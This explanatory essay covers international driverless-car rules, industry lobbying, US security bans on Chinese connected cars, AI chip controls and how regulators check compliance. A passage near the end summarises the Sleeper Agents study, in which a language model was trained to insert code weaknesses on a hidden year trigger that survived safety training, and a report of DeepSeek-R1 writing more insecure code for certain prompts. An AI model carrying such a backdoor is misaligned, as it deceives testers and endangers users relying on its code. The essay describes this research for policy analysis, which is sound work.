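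The Alliance urged a yes vote but used most of its 22 pages to argue over what should not become American law. It objected to the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", because no vehicle can overcome blocked sensors or the physics of stopping. It said that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful human driver". On reporting, it argued that a "medical attention" threshold could cover someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and that a trivial bump could cause minor sensor damage that requires the car to be towed.

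The Alliance's most distinctive objection concerns American courts, where a claimant's lawyers can demand a company's internal documents. A safety case is a long written record of hazards the company knew about. If the rules also impose an absolute duty not to cause collisions, that record could be very useful to someone suing after a crash. The Alliance therefore wants legal protection for such analyses. The concern has some force on safety grounds alone, since engineers who expect to be cross-examined on a hazard log may write less in it. But the same protection could keep injured people from learning what the company knew.

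Some of the Alliance's demands are hard to satisfy together. It wants objective measures to replace the human benchmark, but accepts that the research on them is unfinished. It also opposes letting officials judge the safety case before deployment, partly because no government yet has the expertise. Until the measures exist, a manufacturer would mostly judge its own system. The Alliance has a legal argument for this, because NHTSA has no power to approve systems in advance, but the arrangement also benefits its members.

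Industry support for the GTR is therefore weaker evidence of support for regulation than it looks. The Alliance could back the vote without much risk because it would have another chance to oppose any domestic rule that followed. MEMA was more open to a domestic rule and cited NHTSA's December 2024 rule on electric vehicle safety, which took performance requirements from an earlier GTR and kept self-certification. The ADS text would be harder to copy into a domestic rule because so much of it concerns a company's processes and arguments.

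### Carmakers and driverless-taxi companies

For American companies that run driverless fleets, domestic safety standards are a more urgent problem. Many of these standards assume that a car has a driver, so a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may violate them however well it drives. The company then needs an exemption, and federal law generally limits exempted vehicles to 2,500 per manufacturer per year.

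NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how the agency has been removing these obstacles. It has proposed that vehicles without manual controls need not have a gear display or systems to defrost and wipe the windscreen. It also now grants exemptions whose conditions can change, so a company can start with a small service in one area and ask to expand. This suits a taxi operator, which owns its vehicles and can restrict where they go. A carmaker that sells to the public gives up much of that control, which helps explain why the Alliance worried so much about reporting, lawsuits and the cost of reorganising existing paperwork.

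On 10 March 2026, the day the GTR comment period closed, NHTSA's administrator held a public discussion with the heads of Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, and the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. The agency announced the same day that it would start work on binding performance requirements for automated driving. American law requires these to be objective, so they may meet the Alliance's demand for measurable criteria but also move the United States further from the GTR's method.

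The two groups differ in emphasis more than in their stated aims, and they lobby together. Testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee lists the driverless industry's association, AVIA, alongside the Alliance, lorry operators and the National Federation of the Blind. In March 2025 carmakers, technology groups and AVIA sent a joint letter to the Trump administration. According to Claims Journal's *Automakers, Tech Industry Urge Trump to Speed Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2025), they warned that without federal action the country would "cede our leadership" to China. They also asked that driverless lorries be allowed to carry warning beacons on the cab, since nobody would be aboard to set them out on the road. They were using rivalry with China to argue for American rules that would speed up deployment.

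### A deal both industries wanted and did not get

Pressure from carmakers has not been enough to give the United States and the EU common rules. In July 2013 they opened talks on the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), a broad trade agreement. The European carmakers' association, ACEA, and its American counterpart, AAPC, both wanted each side to accept cars built to the other's safety standards wherever the two standards gave equivalent protection. The European Commission supported the idea and proposed comparing the rules in pairs.

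The industry then needed evidence that EU and US safety standards were equivalent. The Alliance's predecessor, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, commissioned a study from researchers in the United States and Europe. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and U.S. Vehicles* (Flannagan et al., 2015) used crash data from both regions and adjusted for differences in roads and driving. It found that cars built to EU standards carried a lower risk of serious injury in frontal and side crashes, while cars built to US standards carried a lower risk in rollovers. European mirrors were better for changing lanes, and American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see.

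These results were awkward for the companies that had paid for them. Each government would have had to tell its public that, in return for cheaper trade, it was admitting cars that were worse in some kinds of crash. The talks stopped in late 2016, after fifteen rounds, without an agreement on vehicles.

TTIP had many other problems, including public opposition in Europe to its investment courts, disputes over food and government purchasing, and the election of Donald Trump. Car rules might have fared better in separate talks. The episode shows that two large industries can agree on what they want and still not get it, but it doesn't show that their pressure had no effect.

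By contrast, the GTR in WP.29 did not depend on settling a dispute about food. Few governments had rules on driverless cars to defend, and voting yes did not oblige any of them to admit a foreign vehicle. Industry pressure seems to work best when companies ask governments for something that is easy to grant. Supplying experts and drafts throughout a long project also helps, and may have mattered more than any letter to a minister.

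Carmakers still want mutual recognition. In August 2025 the United States and the EU said in a joint trade statement that they intended to accept each other's vehicle standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also wants some reciprocity in automated driving between the members of the 1958 and 1998 Agreements. It suggests that NHTSA might assess vehicles through voluntary standards or its consumer crash-rating programme, and that foreign governments might then accept the result. Without such an assessment, a German authority that accepted an American system would have to rely on the manufacturer's own judgment, because self-certification provides no other before sale. AAMVA also asked for mutual recognition, but together with approval in advance, which would give the German authority more to rely on.

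### Does industry weaken the rules?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A company with millions at stake will follow every meeting, while each member of the public has too little at stake to do the same. WP.29 looks vulnerable to this because carmakers had two of the drafting group's four secretaries, and the texts let the manufacturer define its benchmark driver and build its own argument for safety.

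Industry did not get everything it wanted in the finished rules, however. Manufacturers must accept audits, fit data recorders and report events after sale, and companies or their associations have complained about all three. The open-ended approach also has a technical justification, since fixed tests cover driverless cars poorly. A flexible clause may therefore reflect good engineering, successful lobbying or both, and it is difficult to tell which from the text alone.

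The usual reply to Stigler's worry is that regulators need the companies. A manufacturer knows how its software fails, owns the simulation and has the records from its test fleet. A committee that excluded manufacturers would have to write requirements for evidence it had never seen. This is a good reason to include manufacturers, but it does not justify letting them decide alone whether the evidence is sufficient.

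NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025, but that figure reveals little about safety unless companies also disclose how far their vehicles drove. If one company reports 20 crashes over 10 million miles and another reports 10 over 2 million, the second company's vehicles crash two and a half times as often per mile. Consumer Reports therefore wants manufacturers to report miles driven with the system engaged, and whether the vehicle had left its declared operating conditions.

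Consumer Reports also warns that without outside review, a safety case could become an "unreviewed" statement by the manufacturer about itself. AAMVA goes further, calling for companies to publish summaries and for an international database of incidents. Both accept that manufacturers will produce the evidence but want someone else to examine it, which is a more practical response to industry influence than excluding the people who understand the product.

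Some critics want more disclosure, but SAFE (2026), an American energy and national security group, told NHTSA that standard access to vehicle data and reporting duties could help foreign governments extract secrets or copy designs.

### What AI companies have asked for

AI companies face the same choice between one rule and many, and have lobbied hard over it, but mostly within the United States. When the White House asked for proposals for its AI action plan in early 2025, OpenAI asked for federal law to override state AI laws and offered voluntary cooperation with federal testers in return. It also described the Chinese developer DeepSeek as state-controlled. Google, too, wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. It asked the government to resist foreign rules that hinder American exports and to promote technical standards through ISO. Anthropic asked the government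 to test models for national security risks and to tighten controls on exporting advanced chips to China.

The companies soon disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In mid-2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, and that September the company endorsed California's SB 53, a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Investors including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, financed a political group, Leading the Future, that campaigns against having different AI rules in different states. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards.

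OpenAI came closest to the carmakers' position in a letter to California's governor in August 2025. It proposed an arrangement much like mutual recognition, in which California would treat a developer as complying with state rules if the developer had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a testing agreement with the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had agreed to the EU code, which gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

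These requests cover the places where the companies have customers. An American AI developer sells in California, other states and Europe, so it gains if their requirements match, but it would gain almost nothing if they also matched China's. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies under Chinese control, wherever they are based. General Motors and Tesla, by contrast, build cars in China and have to meet Chinese rules. Chinese AI developers would also gain little from rules shared with the United States, because free downloads earn them little there.

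American AI companies may even profit from the lack of a common rule. If Washington keeps Chinese models out of sensitive work, American developers gain customers, and a shared safety standard might let Chinese competitors win some of those customers back. Some American carmakers would also like protection from Chinese imports, but they have to weigh it against their sales abroad.

Company leaders sometimes call for international control of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Such statements are easy to make while there is no draft agreement to argue over. Carmakers showed how much they wanted a common text by sending staff to work on it for years. AI companies have not yet had an equivalent negotiation between the United States and China to join.

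### The White House Accord

The most concrete commitments so far are American and voluntary. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

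So the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. Internal controls concern how a company manages itself, so the audits may be more like those of a carmaker's safety management system than an assessment of a particular product. Much will depend on whether the standards let auditors examine test results and unreleased models, and on who sees their findings.

The accord is a domestic arrangement, and no Chinese company is among the six. But it could give AI developers the same interest as carmakers, to a smaller degree. The Alliance complained that the GTR does not settle whether one country would recognise a safety audit done in another. An AI developer that pays for an audit in Washington and faces a similar one in Brussels will have the same complaint, and will have reason to ask both governments to accept a single audit.

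### What would make AI companies want common rules

American and Chinese developers could benefit from the same rule without selling in each other's home markets, as long as both had valuable customers in the same third countries. Suppose India, Japan and Brazil each required a different test for dangerous abilities before a company could sell access to a model. An American developer and a Chinese one would both have to prepare for three tests and reveal sensitive information to three governments. Each would save money and disclose less if the three countries accepted one test, and each could press its own government to help write that test. This would work only if the three markets were worth more than the trouble of complying, and if Chinese developers earned most of their foreign income from services they host or license.

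Fear of being blamed for one another's accidents could also lead companies to cooperate. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Soviet and Western nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which first met in Moscow in 1989. Its members send teams to review one another's plants. The operators founded it because they had learned that an accident at one reactor could turn the public against all of them, not because they wanted to sell electricity across the Iron Curtain.

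AI companies have less reason to see themselves this way. Nuclear operators rarely competed for the same customers, so they could show a visiting team their mistakes without giving away an advantage. AI developers compete directly and guard their methods. They might also escape blame for one another's failures. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down a hospital network, American developers could support common safeguards or ask the US government to ban the competitor's model. A ban would cost them less than the safeguards and might bring them customers.

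## Security bans alongside common safety rules

On 25 June 2026, the day after the United States voted for the GTR on automated driving, shares in the Swedish electric-car brand Polestar fell about 6%. Polestar had announced that Washington would not let it sell future models in America, according to Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models*. The Commerce Department refused Polestar, which is mostly owned by the Chinese group Geely, under a rule that bars cars and parts with close ties to China or Russia, however well the cars drive. The rule exists because those governments might use the cars or parts for spying or sabotage.

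### The Commerce Department's rule

The rule rests on emergency powers rather than vehicle safety law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency prohibit dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over foreign information and communications technology and delegated these powers to the Secretary of Commerce. To ban a class of products, Commerce must find that companies under a foreign adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction helped make or supply them. It must also find an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

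The department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote the rule, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). It applies to China and Russia, two of the six foreign adversaries on the department's list. The bureau says it chose these two because both can legally compel their companies to help their security services, and both have or want a large place in the car industry.

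The rule covers *vehicle connectivity systems* and the software in automated driving systems. A vehicle connectivity system is the hardware and software through which a car communicates with the outside world, such as cellular modems, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth units, and antennas. The bureau first considered six systems, including driver assistance and battery management, but narrowed the list after carmakers and suppliers objected. It left out lidar, the laser sensors many automated cars use, because a sensor can't send anything out of the car without the connectivity system.

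The three bans start at different times, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* explains.

| What the rule bans | Start |
|---|---|
| Sales of new connected cars by manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control, even if they build the cars in the United States | model year 2027 |
| Import or sale of cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity or automated driving software | model year 2027 |
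| Import of Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | model year 2030, or 1 January 2029 for parts without a model year |

The rule covers only passenger vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). The Bureau of Industry and Security promised a separate rule for lorries and buses when it announced this one in *Commerce Finalizes Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chains* (2025). Most open-source software is exempt, and so is code that suppliers finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under an adversary's control alters it afterwards. Otherwise, the rule sets no minimum amount of Chinese or Russian content for the ban to apply. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the bureau rejected a minimum because it would be hard to enforce and easy to get around.

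Companies can still get permission to do something the rule prohibits. *General authorisations* cover low-risk cases, such as temporary imports, and a company that meets the conditions can use one without applying. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a registry of approved suppliers, so that a carmaker can use a listed part without applying itself. But the bureau's *General Authorizations* excludes companies under Chinese or Russian control, which need a *specific authorisation*. Commerce grants these case by case, with conditions set for each applicant, where the risks "can be reasonably mitigated", according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile.

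### Two similar cars, two decisions

Geely also owns most of Volvo Cars, so Volvo needed a specific authorisation too. Volvo Cars (2026) announced on 26 May that it had received one, after discussions with American officials about its governance, technology and data security. Polestar expected the same result. Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026) reports that the company's American head of product wrote to dealers that officials had said they were preparing an approval. Polestar had offered to discuss where it stores data and who can see it, as well as audits and independent cybersecurity assessments. Commerce refused the application in June, and two months later the company was still asking why.

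The cars are unlikely to explain the difference. The Polestar 3 and the Volvo EX90 use the same software and much of the same hardware, and are built on the same production line in South Carolina. Commerce may have found Volvo's management more independent of Geely than Polestar's. It may also have given weight to Volvo's $1.3 billion factory and 281 American dealers. Outsiders cannot tell, because the department does not publish applications or decisions, and the only account of the talks comes from Polestar. Polestar can bear the loss, which analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put at about $250 million of revenue in 2027, or 5% of the group's sales.

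The rule also affects American companies. Ford imports the Lincoln Nautilus from China. Its engineers develop the car's software in the United States, but workers install it in China, and Ford says that the installation alone means it needs permission. In June it confirmed that it had applied, according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). It expected to start importing the 2027 model in January. General Motors, which builds the Buick Envision in China, will move that model to Kansas in 2028.

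Pirelli, an Italian tyre company, warned that the American security rule might exclude one of its products because the company has a large Chinese shareholder. In response, the Italian government limited how many directors that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would make the product in the United States.

### A bill to make the ban permanent

A future president could end the emergency or tell Commerce to relax the rule. The Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026 would write the ban into statute and widen it. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced the bill in July, but its chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that it would need substantial changes to become law. Li (2026) reported in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban* that senators agreed on keeping Chinese cars out but disagreed about which other cars to ban. The committee's version could bar any manufacturer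 in which Chinese shareholders together held more than 15%. Critics feared that this would extend the ban to European carmakers and raise costs for American makers of electric cars.

The percentage matters for carmakers such as Mercedes-Benz. In 2021 the Chinese state carmaker BAIC disclosed a 9.98% stake in the company, and Geely's founder held 9.69%, for a combined 19.67%. If those stakes have not changed much, a 15% limit would exclude Mercedes from the American market, but a 20% limit would not.

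The sponsors tried to fast-track the bill through the Senate on 24 September, while China's leader, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington (Roll Call, *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump*, 2026). A week later they postponed the attempt until November (AsiaOne, *Senators will try to win approval of permanent Chinese car ban*, 2026). On 2 December two senators and two members of the House, one from each party in each chamber, announced an agreement. The new text limits Chinese ownership to 20%, and to 15% from 2030 (St-Pierre, *Un accord bipartisan permet à la Chambre de voter sur l’interdiction*, 2026). This schedule seems to give companies such as Mercedes time to find other shareholders.

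EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) gives the main terms of the House version. The bill would add Iran and North Korea to the list of countries. It would ban vehicles and software from 2027 and hardware from 2030. The hardware list would include some electric-car battery electronics that the Commerce rule leaves out. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1.5 million, or five times the value of the transaction if that is more. The law would expire after 15 years unless Commerce certified that national security still required it, and each extension could last five years.

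By 5 December 2026 neither chamber had passed the bill, but the House had listed it for possible consideration in the week of 7 December. Stumpf's *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042* explains that the House would use a procedure requiring a two-thirds majority, and that the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The bill would forbid Chinese carmakers from building cars in America, which Trump has invited them to do.

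The ban's sponsors also give economic reasons for it. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), the Republican John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices" but begins with manufacturing and workers. Two of his co-sponsors talk there only about jobs, subsidies and unfair trade. American carmakers want the ban too. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which had urged a yes vote on the GTR in March, asked Congress in September to shut out Chinese cars permanently, according to a CNBC report in Ya Libnan's *U.S. Congress set to vote on shutting Chinese automakers out* (2026). A Chinese manufacturer could hope to remove the espionage danger with enough safeguards, but these would not address objections to its lower prices.

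### How China and others treat foreign cars

China restricted foreign connected cars before the United States did. In March 2021 news organisations reported that the Chinese military had barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that the company would be shut down if its cars spied in any country.

Rules on vehicle data followed in October 2021 and apply to both Chinese and foreign manufacturers. They define "important data" to include mapping and traffic data from around military zones and government offices, video from outside the car that shows faces or number plates, and personal information on more than 100,000 people. Companies must store these data in China and may send them abroad only after a government security assessment. In 2022 the natural resources ministry added that using a car to record its position and surroundings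 counts as surveying, which foreign companies must leave to a licensed Chinese firm.

Tesla set up a data centre in Shanghai and kept selling cars in China. In April 2024 a Chinese industry association and a state cybersecurity centre listed Tesla's Shanghai-built models among 76 that met four data requirements, such as obscuring faces and not recording inside the car by default. Tesla said local authorities then lifted their restrictions on its cars. China admitted a rival state's product by keeping the data where Chinese officials could inspect them.

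China will require new cars to have the kind of connection that worries the US government. *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026) reports that a standard released on 2 July 2026 obliges new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. The standard applies to newly approved models from January 2027 and is separate from China's planned standard for automated driving. The safety argument for it is good, because a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault can switch off the affected function in every car at once. The security concern is that the manufacturer could use the same remote access to disable the cars entirely.

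Other governments have mostly taken narrower measures. America's allies see much the same risk but have so far decided to accept most of it. Poland's armed forces banned Chinese-made cars from protected military sites in February 2026. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict suppliers from countries it considers a cybersecurity risk in 18 sectors, including connected vehicles. Europeans continue to buy Chinese cars. Chinese brands had 14.6% of the European market in September, according to Stumpf, and their sales are starting in Canada.

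### Why testing the car does not settle the matter

The drafters in Geneva wanted to know whether a car would fail by accident, and test results are good evidence of that. The same results are almost no evidence of whether a government could make the manufacturer misuse the car, which is the Commerce Department's concern.

If a Chinese robotaxi completes 10,000 independent trials without failing, an assessor can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such situations. That result would no longer apply if Beijing ordered the manufacturer to send out a harmful update, because the car would be running different software from the version the assessor tested. A saboteur could also choose the day and stop the whole fleet in rush hour, whereas accidental failures tend to come one at a time, so regulators can learn from the early ones.

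The UN's cybersecurity rule, Regulation 155, does not prevent sabotage by the manufacturer itself. Its authenticity checks keep out criminals who imitate the manufacturer, but if the manufacturer is acting under orders, the car will accept its instructions because they are genuine. Regulation 156 relies on the manufacturer to tell the authority about important updates, which a company taking part in sabotage would not do.

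A country can see even a sensible safety practice as a security threat when a rival adopts it. Regulators normally want companies to report security flaws promptly, and Chinese law requires it. But the bureau objects that manufacturers must tell the Chinese authorities about a flaw before they repair it. In the bureau's view, this gives Chinese hackers a collection of unpatched flaws in cars that Americans might be driving.

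The bureau concedes that many of these dangers lie in the future. One commenter on the draft rule called them hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian firms have strong reasons to avoid a conflict over their products. The bureau answered that in some circumstances the strategic gain could outweigh the drawbacks. It also pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that had placed itself inside American infrastructure networks. That is evidence about the Chinese government's intentions, and its strength doesn't depend on how safe Chinese cars are.

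An audit can still reduce the risk if it examines the company instead of the car. Officials can ask who appoints the directors, who holds the keys needed to send an update, and where the data are stored. China did something like this with Tesla, and the US Commerce Department apparently did with Volvo. But these arrangements depend on a government's power over people and servers in its own territory. A Chinese parent company could still come under pressure at home, and Chinese law often forbids companies to reveal that they have received a government request. China can make a similar complaint about the United States, where a 2018 law lets the authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

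### Do the bans make the common rules hollow?

A critic could argue that the bans show the GTR is merely symbolic. The United States voted for common rules on automated driving while preparing to ban the sale of vehicles with Chinese driving software from model year 2027, even if they meet those rules.

But the bans may also have made the vote possible. The Commerce Department finished its rule in January 2025. American and Chinese co-chairs kept drafting together for another 17 months, and then both governments voted yes. The talks would probably have failed if China had insisted that the United States admit any car that met the standard, or if the United States had demanded proof that no Chinese company would obey Beijing. Because the United States had another way to keep Chinese cars out, it did not need to use the Geneva talks to do so. This evidence is circumstantial, since we can't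 know how the negotiations would have gone without the ban. But it does show that a severe security measure need not stop technical work on the same product.

International trade law makes a similar division. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 exempts measures that a government considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, for example in wartime. This exemption made it easier for governments to accept limits on their tariffs.

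Keeping security bans separate from safety rules explains the agreement better than the critic does, but the critic is right that the agreement has little practical value between Washington and Beijing. Most of its value lies in third countries such as Japan and Britain, and that could shrink if the bans expand. The Commerce Department narrowed its list from six systems to two, but the House bill would add battery electronics, and the rule already affects a tyre company. As cars depend more on software, governments can describe almost any part as a security risk. If America's allies copied the ban, a common safety standard would be of little use to Chinese exporters, and China would have less reason to keep working on it.

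### The same AI ability is useful and dangerous

Governments can separate accidents from hostile use fairly easily for cars because better brakes don't make a car more useful to an army. But many abilities of frontier AI models are valuable to both civilian and hostile users. A model that finds flaws in software helps a bank repair its systems, a criminal rob the bank and an intelligence service break into a foreign ministry. The bank's engineers and the intelligence service may want the same improvement to the model.

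Governments could still try the same division by agreeing on common rules against accidents and criminal misuse while exempting their own armed forces and intelligence services, as the EU's AI Act does. But a developer would use the same test to show that a model is too dangerous for criminals to have and to show a defence ministry that it is worth buying. A government that accepted strict limits on the ability being tested would weaken its own armed forces and intelligence services. If it limited only public access, its rivals would still have to worry about the version it kept.

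Testing is also a limited defence against hidden sabotage in AI. The bureau pointed out that nobody can find a single line of code that determines how a modern driving system will respond, because a trained neural network makes the decision. The same is true of language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who did not know the trigger could easily have approved the model.

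Even when testers find something odd, they may not be able to tell whether it was deliberate. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. In baseline tests, 19% of the programs the model wrote had severe security weaknesses. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The increase could have been deliberate, but CrowdStrike thought it more likely to be an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. An American company that has built such a model into its products faces the same danger either way, but a government deciding whether to trust the developer would want to know whether the effect was intended.

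### Controls on AI chips

The United States has gone further with AI than with cars. The car rule keeps a rival's products out of America, while the export controls on AI chips, which the same bureau administers, are meant to limit what the rival can build. When the bureau introduced the controls in October 2022, it argued that China was using advanced computing to produce weapons and to make military decisions faster and more accurate.

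Since October 2023 the main limit has depended on a chip's *total processing performance*, which is how many trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. Exporting a chip that scores 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. The newer H100 scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese customers, scores about 2,400 but has fast memory, which helps a trained model answer users quickly.

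The controls have changed with the politics. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. According to the CNBC report in Ya Libnan, the US government had tightened its limits on chips and computing power by the end of November 2026, and Chinese AI companies faced delays to new models. A truce in the two countries' trade dispute was due to expire the following January.

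These controls are a larger obstacle to common safety rules than a ban on products. Volvo could keep its American market by satisfying the Commerce Department about its governance and data. A Chinese AI developer cannot get more chips by testing its models more carefully, because the United States objects to what China could do with a capable model that works perfectly. Beijing also has reason to suspect that a proposed limit on training, even one with a sound safety argument, is another attempt to keep China behind. Repeated changes to the controls make it harder to offer relief as part of a deal, since China would have to believe that the relief would last.

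Supporters of the controls can answer that they make an agreement more likely in the long run, because a country that is clearly behind has less hope of winning a race, and the leader can give up some of its lead to be more careful. This might happen, but the country that is behind could also test less to save time, and a leader that is comfortably ahead may see no need for an agreement.

### Would a government teach its rival to be safer?

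AI safety research sometimes produces methods that also make a model more capable, and a government may not want its rival to have those.

The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues developed the modern version in 2017, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models. Human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method made models less likely to produce harmful text and much more useful to customers, and it was central to the success of ChatGPT.

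A government deciding whether to share such a method has to weigh the lower risk of an accident against any help the method gives the rival's military. Suppose an accident in the rival's laboratory would do the government 100 units of harm, and the method would cut the chance of one from 5% to 3%. Sharing then reduces the expected harm by 2 units. If the method also speeds up the rival's military AI, and this does the government 3 units of harm, the government will keep the method secret, although sharing it would make an accident less likely. If the military harm is only 1 unit, the government should share.

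Governments have sometimes judged the risk of sharing safety technology with a rival to be acceptable. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about the electronic locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without a code. The locks made an unauthorised launch less likely without making the weapons more powerful. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) examines this history and argues that such sharing depends on the technology's complexity as well as on politics. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but more complicated systems require engineers from both sides to work closely together, which exposes more secrets and requires more trust.

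Some AI safety methods are safer to share with a rival than others. A government could describe a good procedure for reporting incidents, or the reasons for keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches, without revealing much. Teaching a rival to train a more obedient model is riskier, since a military wants obedience too. Advice on protecting models from theft is harder to classify. Every government would prefer that terrorists did not steal a dangerous Chinese or American model, but advice that helped China keep thieves out would also help it keep out American spies.

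## Checking compliance in vehicles and in AI laboratories

A government can safely share a rule with a rival only if it can find out whether the rival follows it. With cars, it mostly checks the ones that reach its own roads, and it gets several chances to do so.

### How regulators check a car

Type approval starts with an audit of the manufacturer and tests of the vehicle type, but a manufacturer could prepare one car by hand to pass the tests. Officials therefore also check *conformity of production*, meaning that the cars leaving the factory match the approved one. They may visit the factory, read its test records and pick out cars for their own tests. If the cars don't match, officials may withdraw the approval.

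The United States does not require government approval before cars are sold. Instead, NHTSA buys new cars from dealers and has laboratories test them against the federal standards. A manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses.

After vehicles are sold, some of the best evidence comes from people with no connection to the manufacturer. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. The district had video from cameras on the buses. NHTSA was already investigating a similar incident in Atlanta, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles.

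Companies' own reports are less dependable. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million.

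Very little of this checking requires the importing government to trust the exporting one. If Chinese officials concealed every crash in China, German officials would still see the crashes in Germany. They could buy the same model, take it apart, crash it into a wall and block further imports. Mutual recognition does need trust, as Russia's complaints about uninspected factories showed, but even a government that accepts a foreign certificate can test the car afterwards.

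### How Volkswagen got past the tests

Buying a car and testing it is a poor way to check compliance if the manufacturer has designed the car to behave differently during a test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Software in the cars compared the steering angle, speed, running time and air pressure with the pattern of the test, and ran the exhaust treatment fully only when they matched. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

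A small outside study exposed the deception. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. The council expected good results because American limits were stricter than European ones. In 2014 the engineers reported that two Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory exceeded the limit on the road, a Jetta by 15 to 35 times and a Passat by 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

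Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and carried out a recall that made little difference. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to certify its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The company pleaded guilty in an American court in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of a much larger settlement with owners and regulators.

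European authorities had approved most of these cars and had less excuse than the Americans for missing the problem. The European Commission's own research centre had reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. But manufacturers paid the laboratories that did the testing and could choose which country's authority to apply to, so an authority known for strictness could lose business to authorities in other countries.

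The EU changed both its emissions test and how it enforces the rules. Since September 2017, new vehicle types have had to pass an emissions test on public roads, where there is no fixed pattern for software to detect. WP.29 later adopted a similar test as UN Regulation 168. Since September 2020, each member state has also had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before. With 10.8 million new cars a year, that comes to only about 270 checks across the EU, but manufacturers cannot know which models the authorities will pick. The Commission can now also test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

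### The same checks on an AI model

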